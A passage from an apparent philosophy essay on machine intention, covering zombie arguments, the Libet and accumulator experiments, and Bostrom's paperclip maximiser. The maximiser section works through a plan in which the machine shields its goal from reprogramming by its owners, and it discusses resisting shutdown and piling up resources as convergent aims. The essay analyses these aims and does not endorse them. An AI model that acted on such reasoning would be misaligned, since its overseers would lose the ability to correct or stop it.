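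It matters more where the zombie's answers come from. A machine could report "I am booking a ticket" by reading a log of the keys it had pressed, and that would be observation, even though it was observing itself. The zombie's answer comes from the plan that moves its fingers, as Anna's does. If it clicks on Sunday by mistake, it changes the booking and not its account of what it was doing, much as Anscombe's shopper has to put back the margarine. (Whether language models can report on their own states in a comparable way is a matter for experiment.)

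Anscombe's followers can reasonably reply that knowing requires understanding what one says as well as giving the right answer from the right source. But this returns the dispute to whether the zombie's states are about trains and tickets, so practical knowledge gives no separate reason to deny that the zombie has intentions. According to Semler, Sebastián argues that awareness of one's own actions requires first-person representations, but leaves open whether those require consciousness.

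### Responding to reasons

An agent that intends to travel should also be able to change its mind for a reason. Semler divides responsiveness to moral reasons into three abilities. In her example, Aleks can take a short route home that would injure a bystander or a longer one that would injure nobody. He has to notice that the injury matters, count it against the shorter route, and choose accordingly, so that he would have chosen differently had the facts been different. She argues that each ability requires having information and using it correctly, and that people can get the information without feeling anything, for example when somebody tells them that someone else is in pain.

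Carissa Véliz objects that an agent must feel the pull of a reason. Semler agrees that people usually do. But she says that if we learned that someone had made a series of flexible moral decisions without any feelings influencing them, we would not conclude that this person had been unresponsive to reasons.

This is convincing when the reason is something like a rail strike, which makes the zombie cancel its ticket just as it makes Anna cancel hers. It is less convincing when the reason concerns experience itself, for example that the sister will be hurt if nobody comes. Semler points out that people can understand the gravity of being a refugee without having been one. Véliz answers that these people have felt pain of some kind, and that a being that has never felt pleasure or pain could not understand why hurting anyone is wrong. Semler admits that her own claim is somewhat speculative,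 because no existing entity has moral understanding without consciousness, but she asks her opponents to explain why only experience could supply that understanding. Even if Véliz is right about morality, a being that doesn't understand why hurting people is wrong could still intend to catch a train.

### Sampling and choosing

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, reaches a negative verdict about language models that looks like the opposite of Semler's.

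1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can bear commitments.
2. Such an agent must have original aboutness, which Keshet calls intrinsic intentionality, and must be able to take its actions as its own.
3. Agency of this kind is the free will that responsibility requires.
4. Transformer-based systems, which include most large language models, lack both of the features in step 2.
5. So they are not morally responsible.

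Keshet does not mention phenomenal consciousness in any step of his argument. He comes closest in step 2, where he requires an agent's states to be meaningful for the agent itself. His example of something that lacks this is a thermometer, which does not experience or understand temperature. But he stays neutral about what original aboutness ultimately is. Steps 1 and 3 are about responsibility and free will. Step 4 depends on how language models work. A model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of one), and a sampling procedure picks one from that distribution. Keshet argues that random variation between runs is not choice, and that a model trained to predict text has no access to what the text is about.

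The facts about sampling do not apply to the zombie, which has a copy of Anna's brain, or to an unconscious machine built on other principles. Semler and Keshet can both be right about current language models, since Semler does not claim that any existing system is a moral agent. They disagree about whether the right organisation could ever be enough. Keshet replies to functionalists that having equivalent inputs and outputs does not make a system's states meaningful for it. But functionalists also care about the causes and effects of states inside the system, and the zombie matches Anna there too. Keshet's reply does not address that version of functionalism.

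Step 4 can be questioned even for language models. Keshet is right that randomness is not choice, but randomness does not rule choice out. Anna could toss a coin to pick a train and still intend to catch that train. To find out whether a model has settled on anything, researchers would have to study how the rest of its computation uses a sampled outcome, not just the sampling step. Keshet also writes that sampling is not used during training. That is true while a model learns to predict existing text, but when developers later train it by reward, they sample answers from it and reinforce the successful ones.

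Making a language model conscious might not remove Keshet's doubts. *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models* (Krzanowski, 2025) uses a thought experiment about copying hieroglyphs to argue that consciousness is not enough for meaning, even in someone pursuing a goal. A copyist may see every sign clearly without knowing what any of them means, but still intends to copy them. Understanding symbols is therefore different from intending to produce them, and an argument that a machine lacks understanding does not by itself show that it lacks intention.

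### What follows if zombies are conceivable

Calling zombies conceivable means that their description contains no hidden contradiction. Something conceivable can still be impossible. Someone who knows no chemistry, for example, can conceive of water without hydrogen. David Chalmers, whose *The Conscious Mind* (1996) made zombies a standard example, argued that because zombies are conceivable they are possible, and that physicalism is therefore false. A physicalist can reply that zombies, like water without hydrogen, are conceivable but impossible.

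Semler defines a zombie as a functional duplicate, which could be made of silicon. The question about machines doesn't require a physical duplicate. A physicalist who thinks consciousness depends on living tissue can accept that a silicon zombie is possible while denying that a physical copy of Anna could lack experience.

The conceivability of zombies also leaves open whether the zombie intends to travel. Anyone who accepts it must agree that a description of causal roles does not by itself imply experience, but the same description might still imply intention. Functionalists about intention think it does. Those who disagree have to find something in the idea of intending that no causal role supplies.

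Some people find zombies inconceivable because they think that being conscious just is having the right organisation. They do not have to conclude that intention requires consciousness. Their view implies that anything with all of Anna's causal roles is conscious, but the delivery robot has only a few of those roles. Those few might be enough for an intention but not for experience.

Functionalism about belief has an awkward result if zombies are conceivable. Before it leaves, the zombie says it is looking forward to the weekend, and if asked, it says it is conscious. On a functionalist account, it falsely believes that it is conscious. The same kinds of events in Anna's brain lead her to say the same words. So if she knows that she is conscious and the zombie has only a false belief, her evidence must be the experience itself, which made no difference to what she said.

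## Experiments on human action: intention before and without awareness

Experimenters can time when people become aware of an intention and compare that with activity in their brains and muscles. If awareness comes late or not at all, at least some of what people attribute to conscious intention happens without it. These experiments bear directly on whether every intention is conscious, but much less directly on whether only a creature capable of consciousness can intend anything.

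### Libet's clock

The best-known experiment of this kind is by Libet, Gleason and colleagues (1983), in *Time of Conscious Intention to Act*. Students watched a spot of light that circled a dial every 2.56 seconds. After one full turn, they could flex the fingers or wrist of their right hand whenever they felt like it, and were told to let the urge "appear on its own". Afterwards, they reported where the spot had been when they first became aware of wanting to move.

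Electrodes on the forearm showed when the muscle became active. Others on the scalp picked up the readiness potential, a slow negative shift in voltage that precedes voluntary movements. It is too faint to measure reliably in a single trial, so the researchers averaged 40 trials at a time.

Five students provided usable data. On average, they reported feeling the urge to move about 200 milliseconds before the muscle became active. In most of the series in which they described every movement as spontaneous, the readiness potential began about 550 milliseconds before the movement, and so about 350 before the reported urge. In series that included some planning, it began about a second before the movement. The result was weakest in five series where the readiness potential began only 87 milliseconds before the reported urge by the main measure of onset, but 334 by a second measure.

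The clock gave only rough timings. Students dated a faint, unpredictable pulse on the hand about 50 milliseconds too early on average. They also reported moving about 85 milliseconds before the muscle was active, and the average time of the urge ranged from 54 to 422 milliseconds before movement in different series. These errors matter, but they are probably too small to explain a gap of 350 milliseconds.

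Libet and colleagues concluded that the brain "decides" to begin a spontaneous act, or at least to prepare it, before the person is aware of deciding. As *Volition and the Brain* (2018) explains, they reasoned that causes must precede effects, so an urge that arrives after the build-up of brain activity has begun cannot have started it. The urge could still affect the movement, which comes about 200 milliseconds later, and Libet thought that people could use this interval to veto the act. Some of his students said they had felt urges and let them pass.

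The 1983 paper also restricted its conclusion to acts performed without deliberation. Libet later suggested that some features of these simple acts "may be applicable to all consciously intended acts" (quoted in *Free Will, Moral Responsibility, and Scientific Epiphenomenalism*). His experiment provides no evidence for that extension, and even the narrower conclusion depends on treating the start of the readiness potential as the start of a decision.

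### Random activity that reaches a threshold

Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, proposed a different explanation of the build-up. A student in Libet's experiment has to move at some point but has no reason to choose one moment over another. They suggested that activity in the brain's motor areas therefore rises close to the threshold for movement, and a random fluctuation eventually carries it over.

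Their model is called a leaky stochastic accumulator. If x is the level of activity, its change over a short time Δt is

change in x = (I − kx)Δt + noise.

Here I is a steady input from the general instruction to move soon, and k is the rate at which activity leaks away. Without noise, x would settle at I/k. For example, if I is 1 and k is 0.5, x would settle at 2, so with a threshold of 3, only a run of upward fluctuations could trigger a movement.

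This can produce a smooth build-up in the average even if nothing in the brain is preparing for the particular moment of movement. Experimenters line up their recordings at the movement and average the activity before it. In a simpler process, the level goes up or down by 1 at random, and a movement occurs when it first reaches 3. One step before the movement, the level must have been 2. Two steps before, it must have been 1, because a level of 3 would already have caused a movement. The average therefore climbs towards the threshold, even though each step was equally likely to go up or down. Occasions when the level reached 2 and fell back don't enter the average because no movement followed.

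Schurger and colleagues repeated Libet's task with 16 people, two of whom had no identifiable readiness potential. They chose the model's settings to match how long people waited before moving, and with those settings the model closely reproduced the shape of the readiness potential from 3 seconds to 0.15 seconds before the movement (r² = 0.96).

They also tested a new prediction with a second task, in which a click sometimes interrupted the wait and people had to press the button as fast as they could. If activity is always drifting towards and away from the threshold, the fastest responses should occur when it is already close. A slow negative shift should therefore precede the click on those trials, although nobody could know that a click was coming. The researchers found this shift when they compared the fastest third of responses with the slowest third. They left out trials in which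 people said "coincidence" to report that the click came just as they were about to move. Fast responses were no more common late in a trial than early, so growing readiness during the wait doesn't explain them.

On this model, the brain makes its decision when activity crosses the threshold, about 150 milliseconds before the button press. People in the same experiment reported feeling the urge to press 152 milliseconds before it. The claim that the brain decides well before the person knows therefore loses its main support.

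Libet and colleagues had anticipated this kind of objection and replied that something would have to bias the random activity from the moment the averaged potential began to rise, so an unconscious trigger would still come first. This reply fails because the average of the simple process with a threshold of 3 rises without any such bias. The accumulator does have a steady push, but it is present from early in the trial and comes from a task the person knowingly accepted.

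Schurger and colleagues said that the readiness potential could reflect spontaneous activity, but that their study did not prove that it does. Some later findings fit their account. According to *Stoicism, mindfulness, and the brain* (2025), the voltage shifts in the positive direction in about a third of individual trials, though the person still presses the button. *Free Will and Neuroscience* (2016) describes work by Alexander and colleagues in which a readiness potential also accompanied decisions that involved no movement, which makes it hard to regard the potential as preparation for a particular movement.

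Other evidence is less favourable. Brain activity becomes less variable before self-initiated actions than before cued ones, and an accumulator model reproduces this only if the noise decreases beforehand. That decrease might be a form of preparation. *Probing for intentions* (2025) describes the meaning of the readiness potential as still contested, but concludes that the early part does not reflect awareness of preparing to move.

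None of this shows that the conscious urge causes the movement. Schurger and colleagues distinguish the neural decision from the feeling of deciding and leave open whether the feeling does anything. They weaken the argument that awareness comes too late to affect the movement, but someone could still hold that awareness has no effect even when it comes early enough.

### Predicting the urge from single neurons

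Surgeons sometimes implant electrodes in the brains of people with severe epilepsy to find where their seizures begin. In *Internally Generated Preactivation of Single Neurons in Human Medial Frontal Cortex*, Fried, Mukamel and Kreiman (2011) gave Libet's task to 12 such patients, who pressed a key when they felt the urge. The researchers recorded 1,019 units, each a single neuron or a small group whose signals they couldn't separate.

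In the medial frontal lobe, which includes areas involved in planning movement, 128 of 760 units (17%) changed their firing rate before the reported urge, compared with 20 of 259 (8%) in the temporal lobe. Fried and colleagues then trained a program to distinguish activity shortly before the urge from activity one to two seconds earlier. Guessing would be right half the time. With 256 units from the supplementary motor area, the program was right more than 80% of the time as early as 700 milliseconds before the urge.

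Those 256 units came from different patients, and the analysis combined them as if they belonged to one brain. In one session with 37 units recorded together, accuracy was 73% half a second before the urge. This is still well above chance, but far from reliably detecting a decision that the person has already made.

Every trial in the analysis also ended with a key press. The program could detect that activity had moved away from its earlier level, but the study did not measure how often similar activity dies away without an urge or a press. Schurger and colleagues argue that selecting only trials that end in a press makes random fluctuations look like a directed build-up, even in recordings from single neurons. Three further patients could choose which hand to use, and their activity before the urge carried some information about that choice as well as about its timing. This result is harder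 for Schurger and colleagues to explain. They suggest that fluctuations could tip a choice between two options, as when someone is equally inclined to reach for a coffee or a muffin, but their experiment did not test this.

The two groups' views overlap, since both connect the urge with the end of the build-up. Fried and colleagues propose that the feeling of will arises when the combined activity of these neurons crosses a threshold, but they acknowledge that it is unclear whether the neurons cause the feeling. A related 2025 paper, *Neuronal responses in the human primary motor cortex*, examines actions performed through a brain–machine interface, which turns brain signals into commands for a device. It reports that responses in the primary motor cortex coincide with the moment when the person feels the intention begin.

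### Intentions and movements produced by an electrode

In all these experiments, participants choose the timing. Desmurget, Reilly and colleagues (2009), in *Movement Intention After Parietal Cortex Stimulation in Humans*, instead stimulated the brains of seven patients who were awake during surgery. Stimulating the right inferior parietal region, towards the back of the brain, gave patients a strong intention and desire to move the left hand, arm or foot. Stimulating the left inferior parietal region made them want to move their lips and talk. At higher intensities, patients believed they had moved, although recordings showed no muscle activity.

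Stimulating the premotor region, further forward, had the reverse effect. Desmurget and his colleagues report that the patients' mouths or limbs moved, but the patients firmly denied having moved.

These results come from very few people, all of whom needed brain surgery. *Illusory Sensation of Movement Induced by Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation* (2010) points out that one patient's tumour lay near the stimulated parietal site and may have caused the surrounding brain to reorganise. That study stimulated a nearby parietal area through the skull and produced no sensation of movement. It is not a failed replication, however, because it used shorter bursts at a different place in most cases and tested for feelings of moving rather than of wanting to move.

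Later surgical work supports the premotor result. In *Direct electrical stimulation of the premotor cortex shuts down awareness* (2020), patients performed a hand movement while surgeons stimulated their brains. Stimulating either the premotor cortex or an area that processes touch stopped the hand, but only premotor stimulation left patients unaware that their hand had stopped.

Stimulating the medial frontal cortex can also produce an urge to move a particular part of the body, and a stronger current there makes that part move, according to *Selection and inhibition mechanisms for human voluntary action decisions* (2012). It is therefore too simple to assign intention to a parietal area and movement to a frontal one.

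Felt intention and bodily movement can evidently occur without each other. But neither half of the 2009 result is a clear case of intending without awareness. A patient whose foot moves because of a current is not aiming at any outcome, and on Anscombe's test the movement is not intentional, because he didn't know he was making it. The patient who feels a sudden desire to move her hand is aware of the desire, but she has not settled on anything for a reason or planned around it. In Bratman's terms, her state may be closer to a strong urge than to an intention.

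### Goals pursued unawares

Better evidence would come from people who pursue an outcome and adjust their behaviour to reach it without knowing that they are pursuing it. Ruud Custers and Henk Aarts argued in *The Unconscious Will* (2010), a review in *Science*, that psychologists had found such evidence. They claimed that people can begin pursuing a goal unconsciously. This goes further than what most people accept, which is that someone who has consciously decided to go home can drive there while thinking about something else.

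They explained it as a process with two stages. A cue activates the idea of an outcome, which prepares the actions that usually bring it about. If the person also associates the outcome with something pleasant, the brain treats it as worth some effort. Aarts, Custers and Hans Marien had tested this in 2008 by flashing words about exertion too briefly for people to notice. People later squeezed a handgrip harder when those words had been accompanied by positive ones.

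This sort of research, known as priming, has a poor replication record. In 2012, Stéphane Doyen and colleagues tried to repeat John Bargh's famous finding that people walk more slowly after reading words associated with old age. They found no effect when infrared sensors timed the walkers and the experimenters did not know what to expect, but the effect appeared when experimenters had been led to expect it. That study concerned behaviour rather than goals. In 2013, Christine Harris and colleagues repeated two of Bargh's experiments on goals, in which words such as "strive" had seemed to improve performance on a demanding task. They tested 98 participants in one attempt and 66 in the other, and found no improvement in either.

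Defenders can point to a 2016 meta-analysis of 133 word-priming studies by Evan Weingarten and colleagues. It found a small average effect on behaviour, about a third of a standard deviation, and the effect was larger when people valued the goal. The analysis detected little bias towards publishing positive results, but tests for such bias cannot make up for weak original studies. It seems reasonable to think that some unnoticed cues influence effort, but to give little weight to the more dramatic demonstrations.

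Even a reliable effect might not amount to an unconscious intention. People in the handgrip experiment knew that they were squeezing a handgrip, because the experimenters had asked them to, but they did not know why they squeezed as hard as they did. An unconscious influence on how someone pursues a conscious goal falls short of an unconscious goal, and far short of a commitment that survives distractions and shapes later plans. The human findings most relevant to unconscious intention are also among the least secure.

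### Flexing a wrist and taking a job

Libet's students had already decided to flex their wrists by the time they sat down in front of the dial. *The performance of mind* (2026) argues that this conscious decision came before the readiness potential, and that only their awareness of the exact timing came after it. The students had adopted a partial plan, like someone who plans to catch a train before choosing which one. Random brain activity may have determined when they moved, but it played no role in their decision to participate.

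Someone considering a job in another city faces a different kind of decision. She compares the salary with the rent, asks her partner about moving, and may change her mind if she learns the company is in debt. Once she accepts, she gives notice at her old job and starts looking for a flat. Her decision responds to reasons and organises months of action, and it would make little sense to ask her when it began to the nearest 50 milliseconds.

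*Action fluency and conscious intention* (2026) notes that researchers have no agreed definition of voluntary action. It describes a proposed cluster of features: the agent is conscious of the action, the action is spontaneous or innovative, nothing external immediately triggers it, and it is directed at a goal or responsive to reasons. Most experiments focus on one of these features. Libet's focused on spontaneity, and his instructions removed nearly every reason for choosing a particular moment. In the job decision, there are plenty of reasons, but there may also be an obvious trigger, such as an emailed offer.

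In *Voluntary action as problem-solving*, Seghezzi, Yon and Haggard (2025) used brain imaging to study longer actions, in which people pursue goals through several intermediate stages. They argue that when a problem has several solutions, finding a path through it requires both planning and free choice, which earlier research had mostly studied separately. Acting in stages like this is closer to what Bratman meant by intention, though still far from a plan such as changing jobs.

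Much of the woman's thinking about the job may also be unconscious, including whatever makes one consideration come to mind before another, so it would be too quick to conclude that consciousness controls important decisions while noise determines trivial ones. Libet and his colleagues acknowledged in their 1983 paper that their results do not exclude conscious control where people deliberate first. Evidence about wrist movements cannot settle how much of a longer deliberation needs to be conscious.

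### From people to machines

"Unconscious" in these experiments usually means that the person did not report an experience. Reports depend on access consciousness, so they could miss a feeling too brief or faint to remember. Libet and colleagues acknowledged that they couldn't rule this out for an early stage of the urge. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence that actions can be controlled without a reportable experience than that they can be controlled without any feeling.

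Even if the unreported processes really are unfelt, they take place in people who are conscious, who understood the instructions and who agreed to follow them. An unfelt process may guide a person's hand only because conscious experience gave that person goals. The experiments can't test this, since none of them includes a participant who has never been conscious. Someone who thinks that brains and computers are alike in the relevant physical respects needs a separate argument to apply the findings to computers.

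If people often control their movements without feeling an intention at each moment, a robot's lack of such feelings does not show that it cannot control its movements in a comparable way. The findings therefore remove one argument against machine intention. A critic could still claim that an agent must be capable of consciousness, which the experiments do not test.

The experiments also don't support the idea that a machine intends something whenever it reproduces the process that precedes a human action. Schurger and colleagues ran their accumulator on a computer, and it "moved" after delays similar to people's. Few would say that the simulation intended to press a button, and functionalists need not say so, because a number that drifts across a threshold represents no outcome and belongs to no plan. The people in the experiment had both a plan and experience, so comparing them with the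 simulation cannot show which of the two an intention requires.

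## The paperclip maximiser: whether its intentions would differ in kind from ours

The computer simulation of Libet's task had no plan and, presumably, no experience. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a machine that might also lack experience but has vast plans. It is a superintelligence, a system that far outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, and its only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It resists any attempt to change that goal, and it turns first the Earth and then growing regions of space into paperclip factories. This happens because a well-meaning team of programmers made a mistake in designing its goals.

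### Any goal at any level of intelligence

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. He calls this the orthogonality thesis, and by intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and means-end reasoning. The thesis answers a common objection, that a paperclip maximiser clever enough to succeed would also be clever enough to see that paperclips are not worth it. Bostrom borrows an example from Derek Parfit, in which a man cares about his future pains in the normal way unless they will fall on a Tuesday. The man would rather have agony on a Tuesday than a mild ache on any other day. Parfit considers this preference irrational. Bostrom can accept that, because the man could still be excellent at planning, for example by scheduling all his operations for Tuesdays.

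Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, concedes that the orthogonality thesis is false taken literally. An agent whose goal is to become much less efficient would not stay intelligent for long, and an agent that needed twenty years to check what its goal was could not function. He defends a narrower claim, that highly intelligent agents can exist with almost any final goal that is simple enough to handle and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence. Anyone who denies this has to say that, for some such goal, a human society with a million years and vast resources could never design an efficient machine to pursue it. That seems very hard to believe. Armstrong's claim is about which machines are possible, though, and he expects real developers to aim at a narrow range of goals.

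Neither philosopher assumes much about the machine's mind. Bostrom thinks the thesis could hold even for a system with no clear counterpart to human beliefs and desires. He comes closest to giving a condition for having a goal when he remarks that motivations may need to be integrated with how the agent makes decisions. In the earlier paper, he mentions the machine's conscious life only with the qualification "if it has one". Armstrong counts a system as having a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions, as a thermostat does. He sets aside the question of how the machine's symbols come to be about anything.

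The orthogonality thesis is therefore compatible with the view that the maximiser intends nothing. Searle could accept every prediction about what it would do to the Earth and still maintain that its "paperclip count" is a number that only its programmers connect with paperclips. We need more details about the machine to ask about its intentions. Suppose that it has a model of the world, that training has given parts of the model the function of indicating paperclips, and that it uses the model to compare plans.

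### A choice among three plans

Suppose also that a modest version of the maximiser runs a single factory for ten years, making 10 million paperclips a year. There is a 50% chance that the owners will reprogram the machine at the end of the first year to make only staples. The machine scores each plan by multiplying the paperclip output of the last nine years by the chance that its goal stays the same, then adding the output of the first year.

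1. It carries on as before: 10 + 0.5 × 90 = 55 million.
2. It builds an extension, which halves production in the first year and raises it to 15 million a year afterwards: 5 + 0.5 × 135 = 72.5 million.
3. It stops production for a year and uses the time to make its goal settings harder to alter, which cuts the chance of reprogramming to 10%: 0 + 0.9 × 90 = 81 million.

The machine chooses the third plan, although it is the only one that produces no paperclips in the first year. It can make this choice without fearing the owners or valuing its own survival. If the chance of reprogramming had been 20%, the first two plans would have scored 82 and 113 million, and the machine would have built the extension. Bostrom calls protecting one's goal a convergent aim, because it would help an agent with almost any final goal. Other convergent aims include survival, greater intelligence and more resources.

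If someone asks a woman in a paperclip factory why she is feeding wire into the press, she says she is making paperclips. If they ask why she is doing that, she mentions her pay and the rent. Paperclips are a means for her, and she would make staples just as readily for the same money. The maximiser's end is paperclips themselves, so it would make staples only if it could sell them and use the proceeds to make more paperclips.

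Yet both are set on turning this coil of wire into paperclips, and both fetch another coil when it runs out. Their reasons differ, but people's reasons differ in this way too. A hobbyist at the next bench may bend wire for the love of it. The woman also has many ends that compete with one another, and as Bostrom points out, people may have no single top goal. Her competing ends make her harder to predict, but they don't make her intention to fetch the coil a different sort of state.

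### The parity argument

Yudkowsky (2008) argues in *Angry Atoms* that a planner can consist of parts that do no planning. He is explaining how particles that only push on one another could produce anger, or a long plot against a rival, but the argument also applies to the objection that a machine can't intend anything because none of its transistors does. A chess program works through possible moves, the opponent's replies and its own responses, scores the positions it reaches, and traces back to the best move now. For this to work, a chain of causes inside the machine has to mirror what would happen on the board. The transistors in Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, did not have to look like chess pieces to do this.

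This suggests an argument from parity between brains and machines.

1. Human intentions are built from physical processes in the brain.
2. None of these processes intends anything by itself.
3. So something can have intentions even though it is built entirely from processes that intend nothing.
4. So being built from such processes does not disqualify a machine.

Someone who believes that a non-physical mind does the intending can reject step 1. For everyone else, the argument seems sound, but it shows only that having mindless parts doesn't rule out intention. No single molecule in a glass of water or a sugar cube is liquid, yet the water is liquid and the sugar cube is not. In the same way, mindless parts might add up to an intention in a brain but not in a computer. Searle can therefore accept all four steps, and so can those who believe that aboutness depends on experience.

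Yudkowsky warns that saying anger is made of atoms explains nothing. An explanation has to describe how the parts produce the behaviour, and his account of search and evaluation does this for planning. He explicitly leaves subjective experience aside. He therefore gives a good reason to think that computation can produce plans, but people can accept this and still think that intending takes more than planning.

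Still, anyone who says that the maximiser cannot intend anything now has to name some other difference between it and us.

### A goal that came from a designer

One objection is that the machine's goal really belongs to the people who built it. Berkich describes this as a counterpart for agency to the idea that a machine's aboutness is derived.

1. An original agent has intentions that no designer conferred on it.
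2. Any intentions a machine has come from its designers' ambitions.
3. So a machine's agency is at most an extension of its designers' agency, even when its behaviour surprises them.

Berkich replies that step 2 rests on too narrow an idea of programming. Some programs evolve. The computer copies code with random changes, discards the versions that do badly and copies the rest again, and nobody needs to know how the final version does its job. Other programs write further programs, partly in response to what the machine's sensors detect. In his view, such programs in a real sense have no programmer. Alan Turing made a related suggestion in 1950 in reply to Ada Lovelace's remark that a machine can do only what people tell it to do. He proposed building a machine like a child's mind and educating it. Its basic rules would stay fixed while others changed, which he compared to the United States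 Constitution.

These examples mostly concern means. Somebody chose the test that the evolving programs had to pass, and mission control chose the Mars rovers' larger goals. The maximiser is an extreme case, because it may revise all its methods while its final goal stays as its programmers wrote it. A defender of derived agency can therefore drop the claim about methods and apply the argument only to the final goal.

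However, the programmers did not want to cover the Earth with paperclips. If the machine's aims were only an extension of theirs, it is hard to see how it could work against them while they try to switch it off. A defender of this view can answer that a badly made gun may injure its maker without having any aim of its own. But the maximiser would look for ways around the programmers' attempts to stop it, while a gun does not look for another way to fire when its maker jams the trigger.

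People also get goals from others. A baker's son may intend to open the shop at six every morning because his parents brought him up to do it, and the intention is still his. Dennett made the same comparison with our genes in his story of the survival robot. Berkich reports that even Baker, who had argued that computers can't act, later wrote that being made for a purpose doesn't give artefacts any "ontological deficiency". The designer's role matters for deciding who is responsible when things go wrong, but it doesn't seem to prevent the machine from having an intention.

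### A goal that nobody shares

Perhaps the maximiser differs from us because its goal is so strange. Bostrom warns against expecting machines to have human motives. He quotes Yudkowsky's example of old science fiction magazine covers, which showed giant insects carrying off women in torn dresses, as if a creature with a completely different evolutionary history would find women attractive. A machine's motives could be even stranger than an alien's, because an alien that had evolved would probably care about things like food, injury or its offspring, and a machine need not.

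Human motives already vary widely, though. Armstrong's examples include saints, serial killers, conceptual artists and people who eat parts of themselves. He argues that if people can build artificial intelligence at all, they could build a machine with any goal that a person has ever had. John Rawls imagined an intelligent man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass in park squares and on well-trimmed lawns. People would find him baffling, but they would still say that he intends to count the blades on the next lawn.

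Anscombe offers a deeper objection. If someone says he wants a saucer of mud but can't say anything about what makes it desirable, even that it would be pleasant to have, she thinks it becomes unclear what he means by "want". The grass counter can say that he enjoys counting. The maximiser can explain why it is protecting its settings, but it can't say what is good about paperclips.

This limits how far we can understand the machine as acting for reasons, but the same limit applies to some human behaviour. A man may feel that he has to touch every lamp post on the way to work, and may honestly say that he sees nothing good in it. He still crosses the road on purpose to reach the next one. If Anscombe is right, the maximiser's wanting is defective in some way, but so is this man's.

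### A goal the agent cannot question

The baker's son could one day ask whether running a bakery is worth his while. Harry Frankfurt argued in "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971) that persons have special desires about which of their other desires should move them to act. An unwilling addict wants the drug, but he also wants not to be moved by that desire. Frankfurt used the word "wanton" for someone who does not care which of his desires moves him. Christine Korsgaard similarly emphasised in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) that a person can step back from an impulse and ask whether it gives her a reason to act.

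The maximiser can assess its final goal in a limited way. Bostrom describes several situations in which an agent would have reason to change its final goal. For example, if part of the goal took up a lot of memory and would almost never affect a decision, the agent might delete that part. It might also have a goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate. Otherwise the maximiser will usually keep its goal, because it would make fewer paperclips if it stopped wanting them. Bostrom compares this to friendship, since a true friend also wants to go on caring about you.

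But the maximiser makes every such assessment by the standard of the goals it already has. It can calculate whether wanting paperclips leads to more paperclips, but unlike a reflective adult, it can't judge whether paperclips are worth making unless its designers gave it some other standard to judge by.

The maximiser could still have intentions. Frankfurt was explaining what it takes to be a person with free will, and he allowed that a wanton could be very good at reasoning about how to get what he wants. The maximiser may not be a wanton, because it wants its desire for paperclips to go on controlling what it does, and Frankfurt did not restrict the grounds for such a wish. Korsgaard's standard is harder to meet, because calculating what a desire will produce is not the same as endorsing it. But she also held that other animals act without reflecting in this way.

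Young children lack the ability too. A toddler who pushes a chair across the kitchen to reach the biscuits clearly intends to get them, but can't yet ask whether biscuits are worth the trouble. Unlike the maximiser, the toddler will learn to ask, but intending doesn't depend on that. A dog will never learn to ask, and it can still set out to dig up a bone. The maximiser's limitation does make it dangerous, because nobody could argue it out of its goal.

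### An agent that feels nothing

The remaining suggested difference is that the machine has no experience, but many human intentions involve no particular feeling. Stephen Omohundro called the convergent aims of advanced machines "drives", and Bostrom objects that this word suggests a felt tug that willpower might sometimes resist. He says people don't normally have a drive to fill out their tax returns, though doing so helps them avoid trouble.

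But people who fill out tax returns are conscious, and the maximiser may not be. Of the proposed differences, the agent's lack of consciousness is the only one never found in human cases. Whether it would make the maximiser's intentions different in kind from ours depends on the arguments about philosophical zombies, and the maximiser example adds no new evidence to that dispute.

The paperclip maximiser helps show what experience might contribute. Suppose engineers gave the machine a glow of satisfaction for each paperclip, while its final goal remained the number of paperclips. It would still protect its settings rather than build the extension, because the glow does not enter the calculation. It would also turn down a device that supplied the glow without the paperclips. Unless experience is needed for the machine's states to be about paperclips at all, adding it would make the plan matter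 to the machine in a new way without changing what the machine was set on doing.

### Choosing again at every step

A very powerful maximiser would also differ from people in how it holds to its choices. Bratman argued that people need lasting intentions because they have limited time to think. A maximiser with no such limit could work out the best course from scratch at every moment. If it calculated on Monday that it would be best to order steel on Thursday, it would repeat the whole calculation on Tuesday. If it got the same answer, it would be because the facts were the same, not because of Monday's result. An engineer could delete that result without affecting anything, which was not true of the delivery robot's stored intention.

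When the machine places the order on Thursday, it does so to make paperclips, so it acts with an intention. But it had no earlier intention to place the order. On Monday it had a goal and an accurate prediction of its own behaviour, and it would have switched suppliers on Wednesday to make one extra paperclip. People sometimes act like this too. A goalkeeper who dives for the ball acts with an intention she had not formed a second earlier. However, she has also decided to play next season and has turned down a holiday because of it, while a machine that always recalculates never needs to settle its plans in advance.

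Bratman's other reason for having intentions, that other people can rely on them, applies even to an agent with unlimited time. Suppose a supplier will deliver steel in March if it can be sure of payment in June. The steel would yield 5 million paperclips, and the money spent on it would otherwise yield 1 million, so the machine would gain 4 million from the deal. But by June the machine already has the steel, and keeping the money would yield another million. If there is no court and no future business to consider, the machine will not pay, and a supplier that foresees this will not deliver.

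Bostrom suggests that an agent in this position might make keeping its commitments a new final goal, and let others check that it had done so. People seldom need a new final goal to keep a commitment. Someone who has decided to pay in June can simply stick to that decision.

Human intentions also normally come to an end. A person who intends to make 32 paperclips makes them, perhaps counts them, and stops. Bostrom points out that a machine with the same goal might go on checking forever, because each recount would slightly raise the probability that there are 32 paperclips and that they meet the specifications. As long as no other action served its goal better, the machine would keep testing and would acquire more resources for the tests. Cohen and Levesque's definition lets an agent drop a goal when it believes it has succeeded, but a machine that only keeps raising the probability of success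 has no obvious point at which to stop.

These differences come from the machine's unlimited computing power and from the way it maximises, and they would remain if it were conscious. Any maximiser that people could build would have limited computing power, so it would probably need to make plans and stick to them, which would make it more like the delivery robot and more like us.

### Whether frustrating its aims would harm it

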